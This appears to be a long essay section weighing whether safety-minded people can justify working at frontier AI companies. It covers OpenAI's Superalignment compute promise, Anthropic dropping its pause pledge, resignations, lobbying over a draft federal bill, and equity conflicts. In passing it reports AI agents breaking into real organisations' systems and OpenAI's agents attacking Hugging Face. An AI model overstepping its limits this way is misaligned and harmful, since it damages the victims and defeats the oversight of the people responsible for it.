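A good way to test the sceptic's claim is to see whether a company keeps a promise it made before the pressure arrived. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, for use over the next four years.

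OpenAI's promise to the team was less generous than it sounds, because 20% of a fixed amount of computing power becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the same amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received what it was promised.

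Sutskever and Leike had already resigned that month, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and the company said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

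The case fits the sceptic's claim well. Safety researchers and product teams need the same chips, and the success of ChatGPT had made those chips more valuable. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and OpenAI faced no penalty for breaking it. But competition may not have been the only cause. Sutskever, the team's leader, had just helped to fire the chief executive, and a team in that position might struggle for resources at any company.

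### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause developing more capable models if the company lacked adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. The new policy doesn't require a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

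Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors raced ahead.

The new rule is close to the result of the race model, in which a leader takes more precautions the larger its lead, and none if it has no lead. The three-team example also supports Anthropic's reasoning. If OpenAI, Google and others are close together, one company's withdrawal may only intensify the race among the rest.

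Critics reply that the pledge would matter only when pausing was expensive. A company that is comfortably ahead has little need of a promise to make it spend an extra month on testing. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it will rarely have to decide that it has such a lead in a market where nobody stays ahead for long. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

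The critics' argument is persuasive when applied to employees. Under the old policy, a worried employee could point to the text and ask whether the safeguards were adequate. Now she also has to show that competitors are far enough behind, which executives probably know more about than she does. A promise to pause if OpenAI and Google did the same would have answered Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. It would also have given staff at those companies something to ask their own managers for.

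Safety-minded insiders may not have lost this argument. Many people at Anthropic have worried about AI for years, and some of them may have agreed that pausing alone would do more harm than good. If so, competition limited them mainly by changing what they thought was sensible. That is still a problem for the engineer, who can expect to hear the same reasoning from colleagues who share her fears.

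OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for weeks in 2026 after their AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. So companies can accept costly precautions, despite the two broken commitments, but they seem to do so more readily after an embarrassing accident than before one. That is little help if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

### What people said when they left

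People who resign can describe what happened when they asked for something expensive. When Leike resigned, he complained mostly about priorities and resources. He joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research, so he evidently still saw some point in working inside an AI company.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its pledge. He warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't say specifically why he was leaving. Critics have used the letter as evidence that commercial pressure overrides Anthropic's principles. They may be right, but Sharma named no decision that went wrong, and he described the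 same difficulty in himself and in wider society.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, left the same week and explained why in the New York Times. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules. But she feared that once OpenAI depended on the income, it would have strong reasons to break those rules and use what people had confided to the chatbot to manipulate them. She wasn't writing about loss of control over AI, but of the four she gives the clearest account of how money could undo an insider's work, because even if nobody opposes a precaution when the company adopts it, the pressure against it builds afterwards.

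David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic that October, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his charge that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He told WBOI in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared had worked well for chatbots. But he wanted agents that act in the world to have the kind of backup systems that airports and nuclear power stations have, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

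He also explained why he left instead of trying to change OpenAI from within. According to Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he could have pushed for changes to the company's staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were always absorbed in the current project. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches in three and a half years, or about one every three and a half months. On this account, the release schedule left him no time to develop his ideas, so executives never needed to reject them. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

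Robinson mainly blamed overconfidence, not competition. If he is right, different leaders could make OpenAI much safer, and its employees might help bring that about. But if competition produced the culture, new leaders would soon face the same deadlines.

People who leave are an unrepresentative sample of insiders. Suppose a company has 100 safety employees, 60 of whom have real influence. If ten of the other 40 resign and five of those speak out, the public hears five complaints. It would hear the same number if only 10 of the 100 had influence, ten of the other 90 resigned, and five of those spoke out. The number of angry resignations is therefore weak evidence of how often insiders succeed. Some people also claim that the recent resignations are part of a coordinated campaign, which those accused deny. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, but said the decision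 to speak was his own.

Quiet departures are also hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep the shares they had already earned, so some who said nothing may have been as unhappy as Leike.

Those who stay are no more representative than those who leave. People who have given up on changing the company are more likely to have left, and those who remain often own shares and can't talk freely about the arguments they lost. So it is more informative when someone says something that doesn't suit their position, as Hubinger did when he backed Coxon.

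Some of the leavers' claims could also be checked. OpenAI could publish how much computing power the Superalignment team received, and the company's launch dates are public. Hitzig's prediction can be tested against OpenAI's advertising rules over the next few years. Sharma's letter, probably the most quoted of the four, contains the fewest verifiable claims.

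## Whether a company founded for safety can justify building frontier AI

People who leave an AI company because they think it is careless sometimes start another one. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year, and OpenAI's founders had wanted a safer alternative to Google. Such founders argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so careful people should be among those who build it. If they are right, the engineer has a stronger justification too, because strengthening a careful company could reduce risk even if she never changes any of its decisions.

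### Three companies founded by worried people

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI the biggest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never said who sat on it.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit. Its 2018 charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also recognised the danger of a race, and promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing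 and help it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself early in his career whether to work on AI. He decided that the risk depends on the choices of those who build it, and he rejected the comparison of AI to a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought a careful company could lower the risk from other developers' models as well as its own.

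Critics reply that each careful company gave the others one more competitor to race against. The pattern continued after Anthropic when Musk, in 2023, signed a letter calling for a pause in training the largest models and launched his own AI company, xAI. In the race model described earlier, disaster is on average more likely with five teams than with two.

A founder can reply that, in the same model, a leader takes more precautions if its closest rival doesn't much mind losing, so a careful company in second place makes the race safer. But Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he minds losing to some rivals.

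The claim that AI was coming anyway was much weaker in 2010, when few serious researchers were trying to build general AI, than in 2021. Each founder who started a company on that basis strengthened the claim for the next founder. Even people who only warned about AI contributed to this. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

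### Whether Anthropic needs the strongest models

Amodei hopes that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer through its research, example, public warnings and advocacy. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it involves a tension, because a leading company can do more to make the others safer, but being ahead also speeds up the field. A footnote adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This raises the question of how much of each benefit Anthropic would lose by staying six months behind.

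A company six months behind the frontier would probably lose little for most safety research. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models, and the company would find it late, perhaps after the leader had already released such a model. But outsiders can study downloadable models that are only about four months behind the best, and some can study the best ones too. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access to new Claude models as employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. METR didn't have to build a frontier model to get that access, but it did need a company that had built one to grant it.

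The exception is alignment research done by AI. If the best hope of aligning a superintelligence is to have slightly weaker AI systems work on the problem, then whoever has the strongest models and the most chips at that point can do the most good. This is a better reason to be at the frontier, but it depends on the company devoting a lot of computing power to that work just when its rivals are closest to overtaking it.

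Anthropic's early behaviour was closer to staying near the frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. An earlier release might have started the AI boom several months sooner. If it would have sped up AI progress as much as ChatGPT did, holding Claude back delayed progress by between one and sixteen weeks, based on estimates by Paul Christiano and his critic. This was a real sacrifice for a young company, but it stopped making a difference once OpenAI released ChatGPT.

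In March 2024 Anthropic said its new model, Claude 3 Opus, beat GPT-4 on standard tests. Some people in AI safety complained, because they had understood that the company would not advance the frontier. Much of this dispute concerned private conversations, so outsiders can't settle it.

Staying six months behind may also be harder than it sounds. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and it needs that revenue to train its next model. A company that tries to stay just behind the leader could fall much further behind.

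### Practices that rivals copied

Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it fits what other people say about how much AI companies fear losing researchers.

The best evidence for the Race to the Top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 Amodei pointed to his rivals' similar policies. He also said a law might be needed to keep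 companies open about their testing, because their incentives could change as models became more powerful. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes the company's support later that year for SB 53, a California bill that would require large developers to publish safety policies. The bill became law.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for this impressive sequence. METR, then part of another nonprofit, had helped develop the idea. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI would probably have written something similar without Anthropic, perhaps later or in vaguer terms.

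Companies can also copy each other when they loosen their safety requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A framework's thresholds also limit how well it protects people, and each company had chosen its own.

A company slightly behind the leaders could have published the first framework. Rivals might have given the company less attention, but they would still have competed with it for the same researchers. Research methods spread even more easily. In a passage quoted by Glenn Lockwood, Amodei says that other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's way of training a model on a written set of principles. Anyone who publishes a method that works can influence other companies in this way.

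### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic had always looked for a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly, but he now thought this required slower progress. His reasons were that AI was starting to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his fear that more capable agents behaving the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

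He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. He also proposed that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Admitting evaluators is the one step in the plan that a company can take alone, and it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

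A warning from someone who earns money by building AI is more believable in one way, since it could hurt his business. But plenty of people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Bengio had given similar warnings for years without running a company. One of Amodei's two reasons came from a rival's accident, which METR had investigated and described in public, so he didn't need the world's best model to point to it. He may have needed a large AI company to get a public promise from Altman within a day, although Coxon's resignation that week had already put OpenAI under pressure.

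On 30 November Amodei announced steps Anthropic would take on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't good enough by then. The company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It would also test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

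These measures slow Anthropic down, unlike the promise to admit evaluators, but they are milder than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require. The two are consistent if he thinks a long wait is safe only when rivals have to wait too. Punto Informatico notes that Anthropic, like its rivals, had kept announcing more powerful models since September.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

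It is hard to know in advance when a company should stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in an interview that he personally would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases he would ask what stopping could achieve, since the announcement might lead to serious regulation or might only make people laugh at the doomsayers. This is sensible, but it gives outsiders no clear way to tell whether the company has passed the point where it should have stopped.

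### The draft federal bill

An AI company that helps write laws can use its influence to make them stricter or weaker. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI and said that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to pass their own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that after Politico published the text of a draft bill, Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the bill in Congress.

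The draft bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish the results and let outside evaluators check them. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model, but only if a disaster was imminent and likely to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

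In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, so they might compete to offer companies the easiest audit. The draft would require a judge to consider the harm of blocking a model, but it doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model in use. It would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

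Among the draft's defenders, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his comment that someone who cares about safety might still limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

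Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on 18 October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's existing proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay. He said the thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needed a legal test strict enough to prevent abuse but not so strict that nobody could ever use the power. He promised to rewrite the part on state laws, reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

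Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied. He thinks the government has to be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court later, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. But he agrees that the draft's provision letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model is a big improvement on earlier rules.

By 5 November the bill was still an early, private draft, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Amodei's essay at the end of that month was clearer, though it gave principles rather than the text of a bill. Mynavi News reports that he wanted federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter in many areas, and wanted the authorities to be able to block training as well as release. The FRONTIER Act was also changing in the same direction. On 19 November one of its sponsors had proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according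 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may have seen which way Congress was going.

Congressional offices working on AI safety wanted to see Anthropic's ideas in bill form, which few nonprofits could expect. But the position that gave Anthropic this access also gave it interests to protect, and it used the access to propose a weaker bill than the one already before Congress. Its critics, who build no AI, got a promise of changes within two days of the leak.

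### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining

In a November 2025 essay, Carlsmith defends working at Anthropic without claiming that the company is safe. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, because frontier companies are uniquely or especially able to do some useful things, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples include setting good standards for the industry, publishing alignment research on frontier models, supporting the right regulation and raising the alarm at the right time. He guesses that these benefits outweigh the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the AI race. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

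He is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also distrusts any account in which Anthropic does these good things at a crippling cost to its business, so his case depends on Anthropic being able to do enough good at a cost it can afford.

He doesn't think the answer settles whether he should work at Anthropic. As a first guess, an employee strengthens whatever their organisation does, so joining a harmful one does harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thinks some people are right to do safety work at organisations he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He doesn't try to settle in detail the separate question of whether such work is permissible.

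This helps the engineer less than it helps Carlsmith. Her job is to make Anthropic's models more capable, so her work furthers what the company is already doing. If Anthropic does more harm than good, Carlsmith's first guess applies fully to her, and only her influence on the company's decisions could make up for the harm.

Carlsmith doesn't think any private company should be able to expose everyone to the double-digit risk he sees in AI. He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, since the current plan, as he sees it, is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem for us. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the danger. The only defence he finds viable is that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway. Even that problem, he thinks, has an obvious solution in principle, which is for everyone to hold back until they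 understand how to build it safely.

A person can consistently say that no company should be allowed to do something and then join a company that does it, just as a government can support a disarmament treaty without giving up its own weapons before anyone else signs. Carlsmith considers the objection that Anthropic should do what it wants every company to do. He replies that some competitors say they will continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't lead them to hold back. He still thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

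The comparison works only if the company actually pushes for the treaty. One reader told Carlsmith that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views, but that those views didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. Carlsmith had written that he would probably push harder for regulation than Anthropic did. A year later, the draft bill strengthened the reader's complaint.

### Good names and scarce people

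A well-known critic of AI who joins Anthropic also improves its reputation. Carlsmith accepts that people will see his choice as an endorsement, and he thinks they are partly right, since he would feel less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. He published the essay partly to show how limited the endorsement was, but far more people will hear that he joined than will read his reservations.

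Anthropic's good name attracts capabilities researchers too, including Jacob Coxon. It could also have made the draft bill more dangerous, if legislators had assumed that a bill from the safety-minded company was as strict as safety required. But a company that recruits people by promising to be careful has more to lose when it isn't. Anthropic's critics could embarrass it over the draft because they had expected better.

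The other objection is that Anthropic takes people whom governments, nonprofits and other companies need more. Carlsmith thinks this is a real problem, since too many safety researchers in one place may start to think alike, hesitate to criticise their employer, and all depend on a single company's decisions. He joined anyway because he thought his work, helping to decide how Claude should behave, would do more good there. He acknowledged an argument that this work matters little because most of the danger from misalignment comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions.

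His reply is reasonable for a job that exists only inside an AI company. It is less convincing for someone who could test models at METR or advise a government. Outside evaluators will need more people as companies give them access, and every company they inspect can try to hire away their staff.

### Why nobody can compare the two worlds

Amodei says that if Anthropic behaves well, overall risk will be lower than if the company didn't exist. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and Carlsmith notes that even imagining one is difficult, because one has to decide what the company's staff would be doing instead. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, helped it move faster, or lost the argument and left a year later to found the same company.

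The difference could also be too small to measure. On the invented figures used earlier, a company adds about 0.3 percentage points of risk by speeding up AI, after allowing for the progress others would have made anyway. If the chance of a catastrophe would otherwise be 20%, the company's good example, research and advocacy would have to lower it to 19.7% to offset that. If each year of acceleration adds 10 points of risk instead of 2, they would have to lower it by about 1.5 points. No one can estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely enough to detect either change.

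The indirect evidence is mixed. Rivals published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised to match its access for evaluators within a day, so Anthropic's example probably has some effect. Anthropic is also one of a few companies that repeatedly try to outdo each other's models, so its effect on the race is probably substantial. People who weigh these effects differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same record, and those who work at Anthropic have an obvious reason to prefer the conclusion that its work is justified.

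William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that people in an AI race should just pick the action that seems to have the best consequences, because their picture of the world may be wrong or their thinking corrupted. He prefers principles that limit the damage from such mistakes. He points out that people had plausible arguments about consequences for joining the Manhattan Project and for using the atomic bomb on Japan.

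Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

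## How the job changes the judgement of those who take it

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that his colleagues there gave other reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few worried about their careers.

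The engineer's fourth claim is that the job will not change her aims in this way. The job could change them through the kind of people the company hires and keeps, her colleagues' opinions, her pay, or rules that stop her from talking to outsiders.

### Who applies, who gets hired and who stays

A company's staff can become less worried about AI without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 employees are very worried, and the company hires nobody new. If 30% of the worried ones leave each year but only 10% of the others do, 17 worried employees and 36 others remain after three years, and the worried share has fallen from 50% to 32%.

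Hiring can have the same effect. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that most employees who praise their company are being honest, but that they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". It has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risks. Someone could end up doing capabilities work this way without having set out to.

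People who join an AI company for influence will tend to have overestimated how much they would have. If a hundred people who fear AI's risks each guess how much influence a job there would give them, some will guess too high and some too low, and those who guess too high are more likely to accept. This happens even if the hundred guesses are right on average.

A comfortable job can also make a high estimate of one's influence more appealing. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) reports a claim that moving to San Francisco would multiply its writer's influence over the future by 10 to 1,000. The writer saw no good evidence for this, and distrusted how easy it felt to choose a highly paid job in a lovely office with free lunches.

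When people who share a safety-minded employee's concerns leave or never apply, she has fewer allies and therefore less influence. Their absence can also mislead her, because when nobody else in a meeting objects, she may conclude that her objection is weak.

But some companies, such as Anthropic, attract people who are worried about AI, and some people stay at other AI companies while remaining very afraid of it. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

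### What colleagues do to an employee's beliefs

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people who join an AI company to influence it are deluded. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she argues that one person can't influence a company of 1,000 that has duties to investors and is in a race. She thinks "the influence goes entirely the other way".

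A commenter on her post suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. Suppose the engineer is new to a company of 1,000 employees, where each person moves 1% of the way towards the average opinion every week. After a year, she has moved about 41% of the way towards her colleagues' view, and each of them has moved about 0.04% of the way towards hers. In total she has moved them as much as they have moved her, but her influence is divided among so many people that it is unlikely to change any decision.

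Real people don't average their opinions like this. Someone with good reasons for her view may hardly change her mind, and she can concentrate on persuading the two or three people who make a decision. Another commenter said the claim that corruption is inevitable didn't match their impression of people at these companies, and asked Elmore how the corruption showed. Her replies were mostly about how OpenAI and Anthropic had behaved, which is weak evidence about what happened to any employee's beliefs.

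80,000 Hours thinks people are unlikely to completely reverse their views, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But it thinks people who join a company they consider too relaxed about them may become more relaxed themselves.

An employee can also keep believing that AI is dangerous but change her mind about how to respond. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, Jacob Coxon writes that Anthropic's staff expect nobody else to act responsibly and so think they must build the technology themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. An employee whose opinion of rivals worsens every year may end up supporting a faster pace without lowering her estimate of the danger. Coxon also said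 he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his worry was about how people there thought rather than a particular bad decision.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent two years working on safety at OpenAI. He found the people he met there earnest and "dead serious" about getting AI right, though he mostly met people who cared about safety. But he says in *Openness on OpenAI* that outsiders are entitled to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives.

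### Two experiments on taking sides

Researchers have randomly assigned people to a side in a dispute, but nobody has randomly assigned people to work at AI companies and measured their opinions afterwards.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on criminal offenders and score how dangerous each offender was. The researchers told some of them that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution-side score was higher than roughly 80% of defence-side scores. Selection can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the sides at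 random.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave students documents from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000. The students then bargained in pairs, one for each side. When they knew their side while reading, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it only after reading. The students also guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and the two sides' guesses were much further apart when they had read the documents knowing their side. People seem to read the same evidence differently once they have a side.

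These results probably carry over to AI companies in direction, but not in size. The experts had detailed scoring rules and still leaned towards whoever they thought had hired them. Employees estimating the risk from a new model have much less to guide them. They also spend years on one side, often with a lot of money at stake, so their bias could be larger. It could also be smaller, because lawsuits encourage people to take sides, while a company may hire a safety researcher specifically to find problems. Both experiments also measured judgements made over a short period, so they can't show whether someone gives up an aim she has held for years.

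### Whether safety staff should hold shares

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period. 80,000 Hours says that pay often rewards people for staying, at least in the first few years, and that some stay longer than they think they should because of it. But people can turn the money down, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

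The best discussion of whether safety staff should take equity is in the comments under Joe Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic. A critic whom Carlsmith calls Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting equity. Adam thought someone helping to decide how Claude should behave shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee who held equity said the equity barely affected his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something that would be commercially costly. He had found it easy to pledge half of them to charity, and he thought someone who cared much about the money would try harder than he did to reduce their taxes. He thought his social surroundings biased him far more, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much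 effect on people's views as equity.

Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so never consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably doubt him but remained confident that equity was a tiny part of his bias.

The commenter is right about the evidence. The students in the lawsuit experiment had a reason to guess accurately, and presumably thought they were. But the experiment with forensic experts supports the employee's view that other influences matter a lot. Those experts had no financial stake in which side won, yet believing they worked for one side was enough to change their scores. An employee who gives up her equity would probably still be biased towards her employer.

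Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the financial interest either. According to one participant, Anthropic adds three shares for each one that relatively early employees pledge, up to half of their equity. Suppose such an employee has $4 million in shares and pledges half. She keeps $2 million, and her charities are due to get $8 million. If a delayed release then lowers the share price by 10%, she loses $200,000 and the charities lose $800,000. The pledge has halved her personal interest but given her a respectable reason to want the price to rise. The employee who defended equity said his colleagues had pledged so much to causes he supported that he would have had almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he had owned no shares.

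Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders. He said equity might distort someone's view of the risk, or they might see the risk clearly and still prefer what was good for their shares. But he said he wouldn't casually turn down that much money. He could donate some of it, and he also valued security, freedom in his later career and being able to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give it up if he later decided he should.

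This is candid, but it means Carlsmith will make the decision later, when he will have spent more time at Anthropic and may have more to give up. He is waiting because he would know more by then, but the critics worry that the job will also have affected his judgement.

He also wondered what the general rule should be. If only safety staff felt obliged to refuse equity, they would take a large pay cut, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have another reason to choose capabilities work. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid that. It would also remove most of their direct interest in the share price, though they could still fear losing a large salary. The company would have to agree, so a new recruit can't count on this arrangement.

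Some participants thought equity could help an insider persuade colleagues, who may listen more readily to someone who will lose money along with them if the company follows her advice. The public is more likely to believe someone with no financial interest.

### OpenAI's agreements not to criticise the company

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI let departing staff keep their equity only if they promised never to criticise the company. According to the report, which Willison (2024) quotes, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. The equity was probably worth millions of dollars, and people who signed could still lose it if they later broke the agreement. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

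Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe. Hasnain quotes its account of a letter, signed by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, that gave departing staff 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Altman's signature was on a company document from April 2023, and Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but his senior staff signed letters that plainly threatened people's equity.

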